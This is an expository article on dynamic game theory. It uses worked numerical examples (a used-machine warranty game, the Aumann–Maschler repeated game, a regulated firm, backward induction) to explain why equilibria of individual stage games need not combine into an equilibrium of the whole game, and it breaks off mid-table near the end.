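# Why equilibrium at every stage of a dynamic game need not be equilibrium of the whole game

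## Multi-stage games, beliefs and equilibrium

Game theorists often divide a long game into stages and look for an equilibrium of each stage by itself, meaning a set of choices where no player gains by changing only their own. Even if every stage has such an equilibrium, together they may not form an equilibrium of the whole game.

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several players, who may be people or organisations, each choose. Many of its applications unfold over time. Tang, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing*, give the examples of companies competing in a changing market and administrators defending a computer network against attackers. A player then has to weigh an action's immediate payoff against its later effects. Players also accumulate observations as the game goes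 on, so a plan that covers everything they might have seen soon becomes very large. Working stage by stage is appealing because a series of small games would be much easier to solve.

### The parts of a multi-stage game

In the simplest kind of multi-stage game, as the Bocconi University textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) describes it, the active players in each stage choose simultaneously, and everyone sees their choices before the next stage begins. A player with nothing to decide in a stage has one available action, which is to wait. A history is the sequence of choices up to some point.

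We use one small example throughout. A seller has one used machine, which is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and only the seller knows which. In stage one, the seller may take out a warranty on it. The insurer inspects the machine and charges 1 if it is sound and 4 if it is faulty. The buyer sees whether there is a warranty but not what it cost. In stage two, the buyer either buys the machine or declines. The seller gets 3 from a sale. The buyer gains 4 from buying a sound machine, loses 6 from buying a faulty one and gets 0 from declining.

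The machine's condition is private information. Game theorists use the word "types" for the two possible sellers, one with a sound machine and one with a faulty machine. The presence of a warranty, the odds of 1/2 and the payoffs are common information. Richer models keep this division but let the private information change over time. In *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015), each player privately observes their own state, which changes from stage to stage with everyone's actions and with chance. The common information is the public record of past actions and public signals.

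A strategy is a complete plan that gives the probability of each action at every stage, for everything the player might know by then. A player with a mixed strategy draws a whole plan at random before the game starts, while a player with a behaviour strategy randomises afresh at each decision. *Sequential Games* treats the two as equivalent in games of this kind. The seller's strategy consists of the probability of offering a warranty for a sound machine and the probability of offering one for a faulty machine. The buyer's strategy consists of the probability of buying when a warranty is offered and the probability of buying when none is. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player.

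A continuation value is what a player expects to earn from the next stage to the end of the game, given how play will continue. If the buyer always buys a machine with a warranty, a seller who has just taken out a warranty has a continuation value of 3. If the buyer decides whether to buy by tossing a coin, the value is 1.5.

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. With private information, the corresponding notion is Bayes-Nash equilibrium (BNE), in which each type of each player does as well as possible, averaging over what the others might privately know. *Sequential Games* gives two ways to interpret BNE as a Nash equilibrium. One can suppose that players fix their strategies before learning their types, or count every type as a separate player.

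The warranty game has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE) in which the seller offers a warranty on a sound machine but not on a faulty one, and the buyer buys only with a warranty. The seller of a sound machine nets 3 − 1 = 2 with the warranty and would net 0 without it. The seller of a faulty machine doesn't offer a warranty because doing so would net 3 − 4 = −1. The buyer earns 4 on every purchase and never buys a faulty machine.

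In the full multi-stage game, a player can change their plan at several stages at once. This makes an equilibrium of the full game laborious to check, which is why there is interest in the one-step deviation test, which covers only changes at a single stage.

### A belief rests on an assumed strategy

To judge how likely it is that a machine with a warranty is sound, the buyer needs a view of how often each type of seller takes out a warranty.

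Suppose everyone assumes that the seller insures a sound machine with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(sound | warranty) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

The buyer's expected payoff from buying is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so the buyer buys. Without a warranty, the chance of a sound machine under the same assumption is 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125, so the buyer declines.

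Now suppose that both types of seller take out a warranty with the same positive probability. The warranty then gives the buyer no information about the seller's type, so the belief stays at 1/2. The expected payoff from buying is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the buyer declines. Only the assumption about the seller's behaviour has changed from the previous case.

Passing private information through actions in this way is called signalling. It makes other players' beliefs depend on the actor's strategy as well as on the action they saw. Tang and colleagues note that probabilities in a dynamic system are in general "only well defined after a complete strategy profile is specified". The conjectured profile, written σ, is the profile that everyone is assumed to follow and from which they compute their beliefs and continuation values. The common belief is the set of probabilities for the hidden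 facts that follows from σ and the public record. The update rule gives the next common belief from the current one and a new public observation.

The arithmetic above did not test whether a seller would want to use the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Bayes' rule works on any conjectured profile σ, sensible or not, unless σ assigns probability zero to what has just happened. For example, if σ has neither type ever taking out a warranty and a warranty turns up, the formula gives 0/0.

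### Optimal play after every history

As Ouyang and colleagues explain, a BNE in a game with stages can rest on threats that nobody would carry out, because BNE rules out only profitable changes of strategy made at the start of the game. Suppose the buyer has a third choice, to report the seller to a regulator, which lowers the buyer's payoff by 1 and the seller's by 5. Suppose also that the seller never takes out a warranty, and that the buyer plans to decline if there is no warranty and report the seller if there is one. This profile is a BNE. Either type of seller would lose by taking out a warranty, and the buyer loses nothing by planning to report, because the seller never takes one out. But if a warranty did appear, reporting would leave the buyer 1 worse off than declining, whatever the buyer believed about the machine.

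The remedy has two parts. The first, sequential rationality, requires that at every stage t, whatever player i might know by then, the rest of i's strategy maximises the expected sum of i's payoffs from stage t to the last, given i's beliefs and the other players' strategies. This requirement also covers histories that the equilibrium strategies never produce, and the reporting threat violates it.

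Expected payoffs at such a history depend on what the player thinks is hidden there, so an equilibrium must specify beliefs as well as strategies. Consistency requires beliefs to follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Strategies and beliefs that satisfy both conditions form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE). Unlike BNE, PBE requires players to act optimally, given explicit beliefs, even at histories that should not occur under the equilibrium strategies.

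Game theorists disagree about what "wherever the rule applies" should require of beliefs after a surprise. *Sequential Games* finds no universally accepted definition of PBE and calls the result a "mess". In the loosest versions, Bayes' rule binds only along the path that the equilibrium strategies produce. The textbook's own version also requires players to keep using the rule after a surprise, starting from whatever belief the surprise left them with. Even then, two players with the same prior who see the same unexpected move may form different beliefs. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) gives the definition that *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) describes as focal for finite games with visible actions and independent types. Among other things, this definition adds that others' beliefs about a player may change only with that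 player's own actions.

Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced sequential equilibrium in *Sequential Equilibria*. It keeps the requirement of optimality after every history but replaces the separate conditions on beliefs with a single, more demanding one. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, defines this condition using strategies that give every action positive probability wherever a player moves, as though players sometimes made mistakes. Every history can then occur, so Bayes' rule determines every belief. Strategies and beliefs are consistent in the stronger sense if they are the limit of a sequence of such strategies and the beliefs that go with them.

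In the warranty game this adds nothing. In the version where the buyer has two choices, suppose that the seller never takes out a warranty and the buyer always declines. This is a PBE as long as the buyer, on seeing an unexpected warranty, would put the chance of a sound machine at 0.6 or less. Trembles can produce such a belief. If the seller insures a sound machine by mistake with probability ε and a faulty one with probability 3ε, a buyer who sees a warranty puts the chance of a sound machine at 0.25, however small ε becomes. Other ratios give other beliefs. The seller knows the machine's condition, so the probability of a mistake may well depend on it.

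Things are different when the player who makes the surprising move knows nothing that others don't. In Watson's example, a hidden state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the sender cannot see it. The sender picks a test that will report on the state, and the receiver sees both the test and its report before choosing whether to act. Acting pays the receiver 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0, and the sender always wants the receiver to act. The sender's best test always reports 1 in state 1 and does so half the time in state 0, since the report "1" then leaves the receiver with a belief of 2/3 that the state is 1, just enough to act on. Yet under the loosest definition of PBE, the sender may choose a fully revealing test instead, because the receiver would take any other choice as proof that the state is 0. That belief is strange because the sender does not know the state, so the choice of test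 should reveal nothing about it. In a version with finitely many tests, sequential equilibrium leads the sender to a test close to the best one, because trembles by a player who cannot see the state are equally likely in both states.

Opinions differ on whether the extra strength is worth having. Manea prefers sequential equilibrium because it at least has one clear definition, though he records the objection that players have no obvious reason to share a theory about something that was not supposed to happen. Watson notes that applied modelers rarely use it because suitable sequences of trembling strategies are cumbersome to construct and the concept is not defined for games with infinitely many actions. The usual standard for joining stages together is plain PBE, which requires optimal play after every history and Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

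### Two meanings of "stage game"

The phrase "stage game" has two meanings. In the literature on repeated games, where the same players face the same situation each period, it means the one-period game with only that period's payoffs. A clearer name for this is the "myopic stage game". In work that solves a game backwards from its last stage, "stage game" means a one-period game whose payoffs also include continuation values. Ouyang and colleagues use the phrase in both senses within one paper, for the single round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and for the small games out of which they build their solution. Here, "stage game" without the word "myopic" means the version with continuation values.

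Their formal definition of the stage game that includes the future runs roughly like this. Fix a stage t and a common belief π, which serves as the prior over the players' private information. Each player sees their own private information and picks an action. The payoff is

current payoff + V(own private information at t + 1, common belief at t + 1),

where V is the continuation value and the update rule supplies the next common belief. That is an ordinary one-period game with private information, and it makes sense to look for its BNE. To write it down, though, somebody must first supply a conjectured profile, because the beliefs and the continuation values both come from one.

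The seller's first stage shows how much this can matter. In each version below, the seller gets 0 without a warranty, and the figures are the payoffs from taking one out.

| Version of the stage-one game | Sound machine | Faulty machine |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | −1 | −4 |
| With continuation values, σ has warranty rates of 0.9 and 0.3 | 2 | −1 |
| With continuation values, σ has equal warranty rates | −1 | −4 |

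In the myopic game, the warranty is only a cost. If the rates in the conjectured profile are 0.9 and 0.3, the buyer responds to a warranty by buying, so the seller of a sound machine wants to offer one. If the rates are equal, the buyer declines with or without a warranty, so future play adds nothing to the payoffs, which equal those of the myopic game.

A stage-wise equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each stage, each of which is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE) of its own stage game. If the buyer conjectures that the seller insures a sound machine with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.3, the buyer's best response in stage two is to buy if there is a warranty and decline if there is none. The seller's best response in stage one is then to always insure a sound machine and never a faulty one. These strategies form a stage-wise equilibrium even though the seller's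 rates are 1 and 0 rather than the conjectured 0.9 and 0.3, because the definition does not include the matching condition, which requires the strategies found to be the ones assumed.

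## Stage games that count only the current payoff

The easiest way to solve a long game would be to find an equilibrium of each myopic stage game, where players care only about the current period, and combine these equilibria. The result is called a myopic equilibrium. In a repeated game with complete information, meaning that everyone knows the payoffs, it is also an equilibrium of the whole game.

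In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. Defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, so in a single period both defect. If both plan to defect at every stage, whatever has happened before, a player who cooperates today loses 1 and doesn't change how the other plays later. *Notes for Repeated Games* (Modica, 2025) proves more generally that if the opponents' future play doesn't depend on what a player does today, the player's best action at each stage is the best response to what the others are doing at that stage. The argument holds after every history and for any number of repetitions.

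Repetition can create other equilibria too. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who value next period's payoff at least half as much as today's can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after the first defection. But if the number of stages is finite and the one-period game has a single equilibrium, repeating that equilibrium is the only profile that remains an equilibrium after every history. Players must use it at the last stage, so their play at the second-to-last stage cannot affect the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage. For zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, calls the matter "trivial". Each player can use an optimal one-stage strategy at every stage, and the value per stage never changes.

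All this depends on the same game being repeated whatever the players do. Suppose instead that two shops decide each day whether to advertise, at a cost of 3. Advertising brings in nothing that day, but the next day it brings in 5 if the rival did not advertise and 4 if the rival did. In the myopic game advertising only costs money, so neither shop ever advertises. But a shop that departs from this profile spends 3 today and earns 5 tomorrow. The myopic equilibrium fails here because today's action changes tomorrow's state. It can also fail when today's action changes only what the other player believes.

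### The Aumann–Maschler game

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began the study of repeated games with private information in the 1960s. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents one of their basic examples. Chance picks state A or state B with equal probability, and the state then stays fixed. One player, the informed player, learns the state, but the opponent does not. At each stage the informed player chooses a row, Top or Bottom, while the opponent chooses a column, Left or Right. The opponent pays the informed player 1 at Top-Left in state A or at Bottom-Right in state B, and nothing otherwise. Both players see the row and column after each stage, but the opponent doesn't see the payment.

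In the myopic game at stage one, the informed player chooses Top in A and Bottom in B, and the opponent chooses each column with probability 1/2. The informed player gets 1/2 on average from the chosen row and would get 0 from the other. The opponent's expected loss is 1/2 with either column. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a BNE.

It also reveals the state. After Top, the opponent knows that the state is A and plays Right at stage two, and after Bottom, the opponent plays Left. The informed player therefore earns 1/2 at stage one and 0 at stage two.

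In state A, the informed player can gain by choosing Bottom at stage one. This earns 0, but the opponent concludes that the state is B and plays Left at stage two, where the informed player chooses Top and collects 1. The total is 0 + 1 = 1, against 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 from the myopic equilibrium. The proof for repeated games would require the opponent to ignore the row chosen at stage one and mix evenly again. That would not be an equilibrium here either, because an opponent who knows the state can deviate and reduce the informed player's payoff from 1/2 to 0.

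The beliefs in this failed profile are correct. They follow by Bayes' rule from the informed player's strategy, so the matching condition holds. The profile fails because the stage-one payoffs leave out stage two. The first repair is therefore to add continuation values.

### The value of two stages

How much the informed player reveals at stage one depends on a, the probability of playing Top in state A, and b, the probability of playing Bottom in state B. The opponent's expected loss at that stage is a/2 from Left and b/2 from Right, so the informed player guarantees an expected payoff of at least min(a, b)/2.

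At stage two, suppose the opponent gives state A probability q. The opponent can hold the expected payment to q by playing Left, or to 1 − q by playing Right. The informed player can secure the smaller of the two by choosing Top in A and Bottom in B. The last stage is therefore worth min(q, 1 − q), which is largest when the opponent knows nothing and zero when the opponent knows the state. Weighting this by the probability of each first row gives the total:

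½ [min(a, b) + min(a, 1 − b) + min(1 − a, b)].

The first term comes from stage one, and the others come from stage two, after Top and after Bottom. If a = b and both are at least 1/2, the total is 1 − a/2, which is 1/2 under full revelation (a = 1) and 3/4 under full concealment (a = 1/2). Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.05 at stage one but subtracts 0.1 at stage two.

Unequal probabilities do no better. If a ≤ b, the bracket is at most a + (1 − b) + b = 1 + a. It is also at most a + (1 − b) + (1 − a) = 2 − b, which is no more than 2 − a. Since 1 + a and 2 − a cannot both exceed 3/2, neither can the bracket, and the same argument works with a and b swapped. The informed player does best by tossing a coin at stage one, which earns 1/4, and using the information at stage two, which earns 1/2.

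The opponent can also hold the total to 3/4, for example by mixing evenly at stage one, then playing Left with probability 1/4 after Top and 3/4 after Bottom. In state A, Top followed by Top earns 1/2 + 1/4, and Bottom followed by Top earns 0 + 3/4. By symmetry, the same bound holds in state B. So the value of the two-stage game is 3/4, or 3/8 per stage in Renault's averages. His general formula also adds the current payoff to the value of the remaining game at the updated belief, so in zero-sum games the value becomes a function of beliefs.

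### Many stages and the concavification theorem

Over T stages, immediate revelation still earns 1/2 once and nothing afterwards. The average is 1/(2T), or 0.005 per stage over a hundred stages.

An informed player who never uses the information does much better. If the opponent gives state A probability p, ignoring the state amounts to playing a game with payoffs of p at Top-Left and 1 − p at Bottom-Right. The informed player can choose Top with probability 1 − p, which earns p(1 − p) against either column. This is the value u(p) of the non-revealing game. At p = 1/2, the informed player can earn 1/4 at every stage.

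The informed player sometimes does better by revealing a little information and then no more. Suppose the player's first move leaves the opponent with belief p₁ with probability λ₁ and p₂ with probability λ₂. Bayes' rule requires λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ = p, so the average belief equals the initial belief. By the splitting lemma, the informed player can produce any set of beliefs that satisfies this equation by choosing suitable probabilities for the first move in each state. If the informed player then ignores the state, they earn λ₁u(p₁) + λ₂u(p₂). The most they can earn by splitting beliefs in this way is cav u(p), where cav u, the concavification of u, is the smallest concave function that is at least u everywhere.

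Aumann and Maschler's theorem states that cav u(p) is the value of the long game. The informed player can guarantee this value by splitting. To prove that no strategy earns more in the long run, Renault shows that the informed player's action can depend on the state only as far as it moves the opponent's belief, and that the total movement in beliefs is limited. From a prior of 1/2, the expected squared changes in belief add up to at most 1/4 over the whole game, however long it is. The informed player therefore hardly uses the information in most stages. For the game above, the proof gives an upper bound of 1/4 + 1/√T on the average value over T stages, which is 0.35 for a hundred stages and 0.26 for ten thousand.

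The shape of u determines how much to reveal. In the Aumann–Maschler game p(1 − p) is already concave, so cav u = u and concealment is best. Two of Renault's other examples come out differently:

| Game, with even prior | Never reveal | Reveal fully | Best long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent pays 1 at Top-Left in A, Bottom-Right in B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Informed player pays 1 at Bottom-Right in A, Top-Left in B | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
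| Three-column game | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second game, the informed player avoids every payment by choosing Top in A and Bottom in B. The opponent learns the state but cannot use that information, so the myopic equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the whole game.

In the third game, the informed player chooses Top or Bottom and the opponent chooses Left, Middle or Right. In state A, the informed player's payoffs against Left, Middle and Right are 4, 0 and 2 from Top, and 4, 0 and −2 from Bottom. In state B, they are 0, 4 and −2 from Top, and 0, 4 and 2 from Bottom. An opponent who knows the state can keep the informed player's payoff to 0 by choosing Middle in A or Left in B. If the informed player ignores the state and the opponent considers both states equally likely, Right gives the informed player an average of 0, while Left and Middle each give an average of 2.

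The informed player does better by revealing the state partially. They pick a row once, choosing Top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, and play it forever. After Top, the opponent assigns probability 3/4 to A, and the three columns give the opponent expected losses of 3, 1 and 1 per stage. After Bottom, the expected losses are 1, 3 and 1. Either way, the opponent loses at least 1 per stage on average.

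### A firm that hides its efficiency

Regulated firms face a similar choice between using private information and protecting it. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a firm that carries out a project in each of two periods. The project's cost is β − e, where β measures the firm's inherent inefficiency and e is its manager's effort. The regulator sees the cost but not β or e. It reimburses the cost and adds a payment that depends on it.

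With only one period, and under a common assumption about the distribution of β, the regulator's best scheme leads each type of firm to produce at a different cost, so the cost reveals the type. An efficient firm still earns a rent (a profit beyond what it needs to take part) because it could match a less efficient firm's cost with less effort.

With two periods, the regulator can use what the first cost revealed. If the regulator knows β, the second-period terms leave the firm no rent. Laffont and Tirole prove that when β can take any value in a range and the regulator cannot commit to future terms, no first-period scheme separates all the types in equilibrium. If one did, a firm could copy the cost of a type that is less efficient by a small amount d. Because the firm was already making its best first-period choice, copying would lower its first-period payoff only by an amount of order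 d². In the second period, the regulator would take it for the less efficient type and leave it a rent of order d, which exceeds the first-period loss when d is small enough.

Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which good performance today brings harsher terms tomorrow. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories so as not to look too productive. The effect depends on the regulator's freedom to revise the terms. A regulator who could commit in advance to the terms for both periods would offer the one-period scheme twice, and the firm would have no reason to hide how productive it is.

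A firm can also depart from its myopic choice to reveal private information. In limit pricing, an established firm charges a low price to discourage a rival from entering its market. Roberts and Milgrom (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, point out that the price would not influence a rational rival who already knew everything relevant. But if only the established firm knows its costs, its price can signal them. In equilibrium, entry may be less likely, equally likely or more likely than with complete information.

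### When myopic play is enough

Revealing information does no lasting harm if the information soon goes out of date. *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information* (Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2005) studies the Aumann–Maschler game with a state that stays the same from one stage to the next with probability r and otherwise switches. At r = 1/2 the state is drawn afresh at every stage, so the informed player can use the information each time and earn 1/2. At r = 1 the state is fixed and the long-run value is 1/4. For r from 1/2 to 2/3 the value is r/(4r − 1), and a myopic strategy achieves it.

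The informed player must choose the right myopic strategy, however. If r = 2/3 and the informed player reveals the state at every stage, the opponent always gives the previous state probability 2/3, bets on it and loses only 1/3 per stage. When the opponent gives A probability 2/3, the informed player can instead always choose Bottom in B but choose Top in A only half the time. The current stage is still worth 1/3, so comparing current payoffs does not distinguish the two strategies. But Bottom now returns the opponent's belief to 1/2, which makes the next stage worth 1/2 and raises the long-run average to 0.4.

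Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, prove that this kind of strategy remains optimal up to r of about 0.719 and is not optimal at a value just below 0.733. Hörner and colleagues had already found that it is optimal at about 0.759, so no single value of r separates the cases where it is optimal from those where it is not.

*Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Sobel, 1981) gives three main conditions for a myopic equilibrium in games where today's actions change a visible state. Each period's reward must be the sum of a term that depends on the state and a term that depends on the actions. The probabilities of the next state must depend on the actions but not on the current state. Players must also be able to repeat the equilibrium of a suitable one-period game indefinitely.

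The advertising shops meet these conditions. The state records who advertised yesterday, and the effect of that advertising on today's income is already settled. Today's choice affects only today's cost and tomorrow's income. If the shops value tomorrow's money at 0.9 of today's, advertising is worth −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 when the rival does not advertise and −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6 when the rival does. Both shops therefore advertise every day, and solving this one-period game solves the whole game. Sobel uses "myopic" more broadly than the term "myopic stage game" does, because the one-period payoff here includes the action's effect on tomorrow's income.

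*A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"* corrects some oversights in Sobel's paper and shows by example that myopic policies need somewhat stronger assumptions to be optimal. *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models* (Sobel, 1990) gives further sufficient conditions and applies them to fish farming and to advertising by competing firms. The Aumann–Maschler game does not meet the 1981 conditions, even with the opponent's belief as the state, because tomorrow's belief depends on today's belief as well as on the informed player's row.

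## Stage games that include the future, and when they are enough

When myopic play is not enough, the stage payoffs must include continuation values, which depend on later play. Backward induction, which the economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer traces to Harold Kuhn's work of 1953, therefore starts at the end. For a game with complete information and T stages, it works like this:

1. After every history that leads to stage T, find a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and record what each player expects to earn. Nothing follows stage T, so this stage game is myopic.
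2. Go back to stage T − 1. For each combination of actions, add the current payoffs to the values recorded for the history that this combination produces. Find an equilibrium of the resulting stage game and record its payoffs.
3. Do the same for each earlier stage, down to stage one.

In an example from *Sequential Games*, Ann can stay out, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or go in. If she goes in, they each choose B or S simultaneously. Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1 if both choose B, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3 if both choose S, and both get 0 if their choices differ. The second stage has three equilibria, and Ann's best choice in the first stage depends on which one she expects.

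| Equilibrium at stage two | Ann's continuation value | Ann's choice at stage one |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 3 | In |
| Both choose S | 1 | Out |
| Ann chooses B with probability 3/4, Bob with probability 1/4 | 0.75 | Out |

### The one-step deviation principle

Backward induction ensures that no player can gain, after any history, by changing one action and then returning to the plan. By the one-step deviation principle, it follows that no player can gain by changing any number of actions.

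Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* credits the idea to David Blackwell, who formulated it in 1965 for decisions by a single person. It also applies to games because each player faces a one-person problem once the other players' strategies are fixed.

To prove it for a finite number of stages, suppose that a player's plan s passes the one-step test but another plan s′ earns more after some history. Let t be the last stage at which s′ differs from s, and let s″ be the plan that follows s′ before stage t and s from stage t onwards. The plans s′ and s″ differ only in the action at stage t, because both follow s afterwards. By the one-step test, s″ earns at least as much as s′, so it also earns more than s. Its last departure from s comes before stage t, so repeating the argument removes the departures one by one until only s is left. Then s would have to earn more than itself, which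 is impossible.

The one-step test has to cover histories that the plan never produces. Suppose a farmer can dig a well this year at a cost of 2 and, if there is a well, pump water next year at a cost of 1. The water is worth 5. The farmer plans to do neither. Digging alone loses 2, but digging and pumping earns −2 − 1 + 5 = 2. The test finds the mistake only at the history where the farmer has already dug the well, because pumping then earns 4 and not pumping earns 0. *Rational Planning in Multistage Games* (Battigalli, 2026) shows that in finite games with complete information, the plans that pass the one-step test at every history are exactly those that a player can find by working backwards.

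The proof works by removing the last departure from the plan, and in an infinite game there may be no last departure. Suppose a player decides every day whether to keep a vow, and gets 1 for keeping it forever and 0 otherwise. The plan to break it every day passes the one-step test even though keeping it forever would earn 1, because keeping it for a single day still earns 0.

According to Alós-Ferrer, the principle still holds if each player moves only finitely often, or if payoffs are continuous at infinity, meaning that changes in the distant future hardly affect the total. Discounting makes payoffs continuous at infinity when stage payoffs are bounded. For example, if daily payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, everything after day 29 is worth at most 0.9²⁹/0.1, or about 0.47. If infinitely many changes to a plan gain 0.5 in total, the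 changes in the first 29 days must gain something by themselves, and the finite proof applies to them.

### Any choice of stage equilibria works

A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, it gives a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. With complete information, backward induction always produces one, because when players use an equilibrium of every stage game, with future payoffs included, no player can gain by deviating at a single stage after any history.

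It also never gets stuck if the numbers of players, actions and stages are finite. By Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Continuation values change the numbers in a stage game's payoff table but leave it finite. Whichever equilibrium we choose at a later stage, the earlier stage games therefore still have equilibria. (With a continuum of actions, this can fail.)

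The choice can even differ between histories that leave the players in the same position. In another game from *Sequential Games*, Bob first decides whether to burn 2 dollars in front of Ann. They then play a similar coordination game, in which each player gets 4 in their own favourite outcome and 1 in the other player's favourite. Suppose they play Ann's favourite equilibrium if Bob keeps his money and Bob's favourite if he burns it. Bob then earns 1 by keeping the money and 4 − 2 = 2 by burning it, so he burns it. There are three equilibria after each of his choices, which makes nine combinations. All nine give subgame-perfect equilibria, and Bob burns the money in two of them.

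### The one-step test with private information

With private information, a player may hold different beliefs at different stages, and the proof above works only if those beliefs are consistent with each other.

In a variant of the used-machine example, the manufacturer supplied the warranties, covering 90% of sound machines and 30% of faulty ones, so the buyer is the only player. As before, a machine with a warranty is sound with probability 0.75, and buying it is worth 1.5. But now the buyer must hire a truck for 1 before deciding whether to buy.

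Suppose the buyer of a machine with a warranty plans not to hire a truck, and to decline the machine if the buyer hires one anyway. Suppose also that, after hiring a truck, the buyer would think the machine had only a 0.5 probability of being sound. This belief is incoherent because hiring a truck reveals nothing about the machine.

| Change to the plan | Belief that the machine is sound | Gain |
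|---|---|---|
| Hire a truck, then decline | 0.75 | −1 |
| Buy, after hiring a truck | 0.5 | −1 |
| Hire a truck and buy | 0.75 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |

The plan passes both one-step tests, but changing both actions gains 0.5, so the plan is not even a BNE. The proof fails where it removes the purchase from the two-step departure. Removing the purchase raises the expected payoff by 1 at a belief of 0.5, but lowers it by 1.5 at the correct belief of 0.75. If the buyer had kept the belief of 0.75, the plan would have failed the second test.

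The loosest definitions of PBE permit the belief of 0.5 because the buyer's plan never leads to a truck. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth's *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (1996) gave a sufficient condition on beliefs for the principle to hold. Perea's *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002) showed that a weaker condition, updating consistency, is both sufficient and necessary.

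Watson uses a slightly stronger condition called minimal consistency, which concerns two consecutive decisions by the same player. Suppose the player's belief at the first decision gives positive probability to moves by others and by chance that allow the second decision to arise. The player must then derive the second belief from the first by Bayes' rule, even if the player has departed from the plan. In the example, the buyer must still hold the belief 0.75 after hiring the truck.

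Perea's condition is necessary in the sense that, if beliefs violate it, the one-step test gives the wrong answer for some payoffs, though it can still give the right answer for others. For example, if the truck cost 2, hiring it and buying the machine would lose 0.5, so the buyer's plan would be optimal despite the incoherent belief.

Minimal consistency doesn't restrict beliefs after another player's surprising move. Suppose a haulier who knows nothing about the machine is expected to charge 1 for the truck but charges 0.5. Minimal consistency allows the buyer to lower the probability that the machine is sound from 0.75 to 0.5. The one-step test still works, since the buyer then uses a probability of 0.5 for every later decision, but there is no good reason for the change.

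Watson's plain consistency rules it out. Suppose a player regards two parts of what others do, L and M, as independent, and then learns a fact E about L and a separate fact F about M. Plain consistency requires

new belief about L = old belief about L, given E,

whenever E had positive probability, even if F had probability zero. Here L is the machine and its warranty, and M is the haulier's pricing. A surprising price leaves the belief about the machine at 0.75.

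Watson proves that even a moderate use of plain consistency implies minimal consistency and makes every PBE of a finite game subgame perfect. Plain consistency also leads the sender in his example, who cannot see the state, to choose the best test, even when there are infinitely many.

### When beliefs do not depend on strategies

Even with coherent beliefs, backward induction runs into a problem because it starts with the last stage, where beliefs generally depend on earlier strategies that are still unknown. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, avoid this by assuming that beliefs do not depend on strategies. Under this assumption, if two strategy profiles can both produce the same public record, they must give the same probabilities for the hidden state and the players' private information, given that record.

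If π is the common belief and z is the new public observation, the update rule then has the form

π at t + 1 = F(π at t, z).

Without the assumption, F would also depend on the players' strategies at stage t. The assumption applies to every public record that some strategies could produce, so it also determines the common belief after a surprise.

One-step delayed sharing satisfies this assumption. Each player sees a private signal about the current state and acts, and at the next stage everyone learns all the signals and actions. Nobody needs to infer a signal from an action, because both become public together. A longer delay generally breaks the assumption, because players then have to use strategies to guess recent actions that affected the state. But if actions affect only costs, and the players share their signals but not their actions, a delay of any length satisfies the assumption.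 The original warranty game violates the assumption because the buyer sees the seller's action but not the machine's condition.

Nayyar and colleagues give an example with two stages and one-step delayed sharing. The state starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Player 1 sees the state, while player 2 sees a signal that is wrong one time in three. Each player chooses 0 or 1 and wants to keep their own total cost low. The table lists player 1's cost first, then player 2's.

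| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Costs in state 0 | Costs in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

If the players choose different actions at stage one, the next state is 1 with probability 3/5. If they choose the same action, the probability is 3/4 after state 0 and 1/2 after state 1. By stage two the players know the first state and both actions, so they can use these probabilities as their beliefs without knowing anyone's strategy.

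In stage two, one BNE is for both players to choose 1 whatever they see. Player 2's cost is then 0. Player 1's cost is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, whichever action player 1 takes. Player 1's expected future cost is therefore the probability that the second state is 1, and player 2's is 0.

At stage one, suppose player 2 chooses the opposite of their signal. Player 1's expected current and future costs are:

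| What player 1 sees | Cost of choosing 0 | Cost of choosing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 0.33 + 0.65 = 0.98 | 0 + 0.70 = 0.70 |
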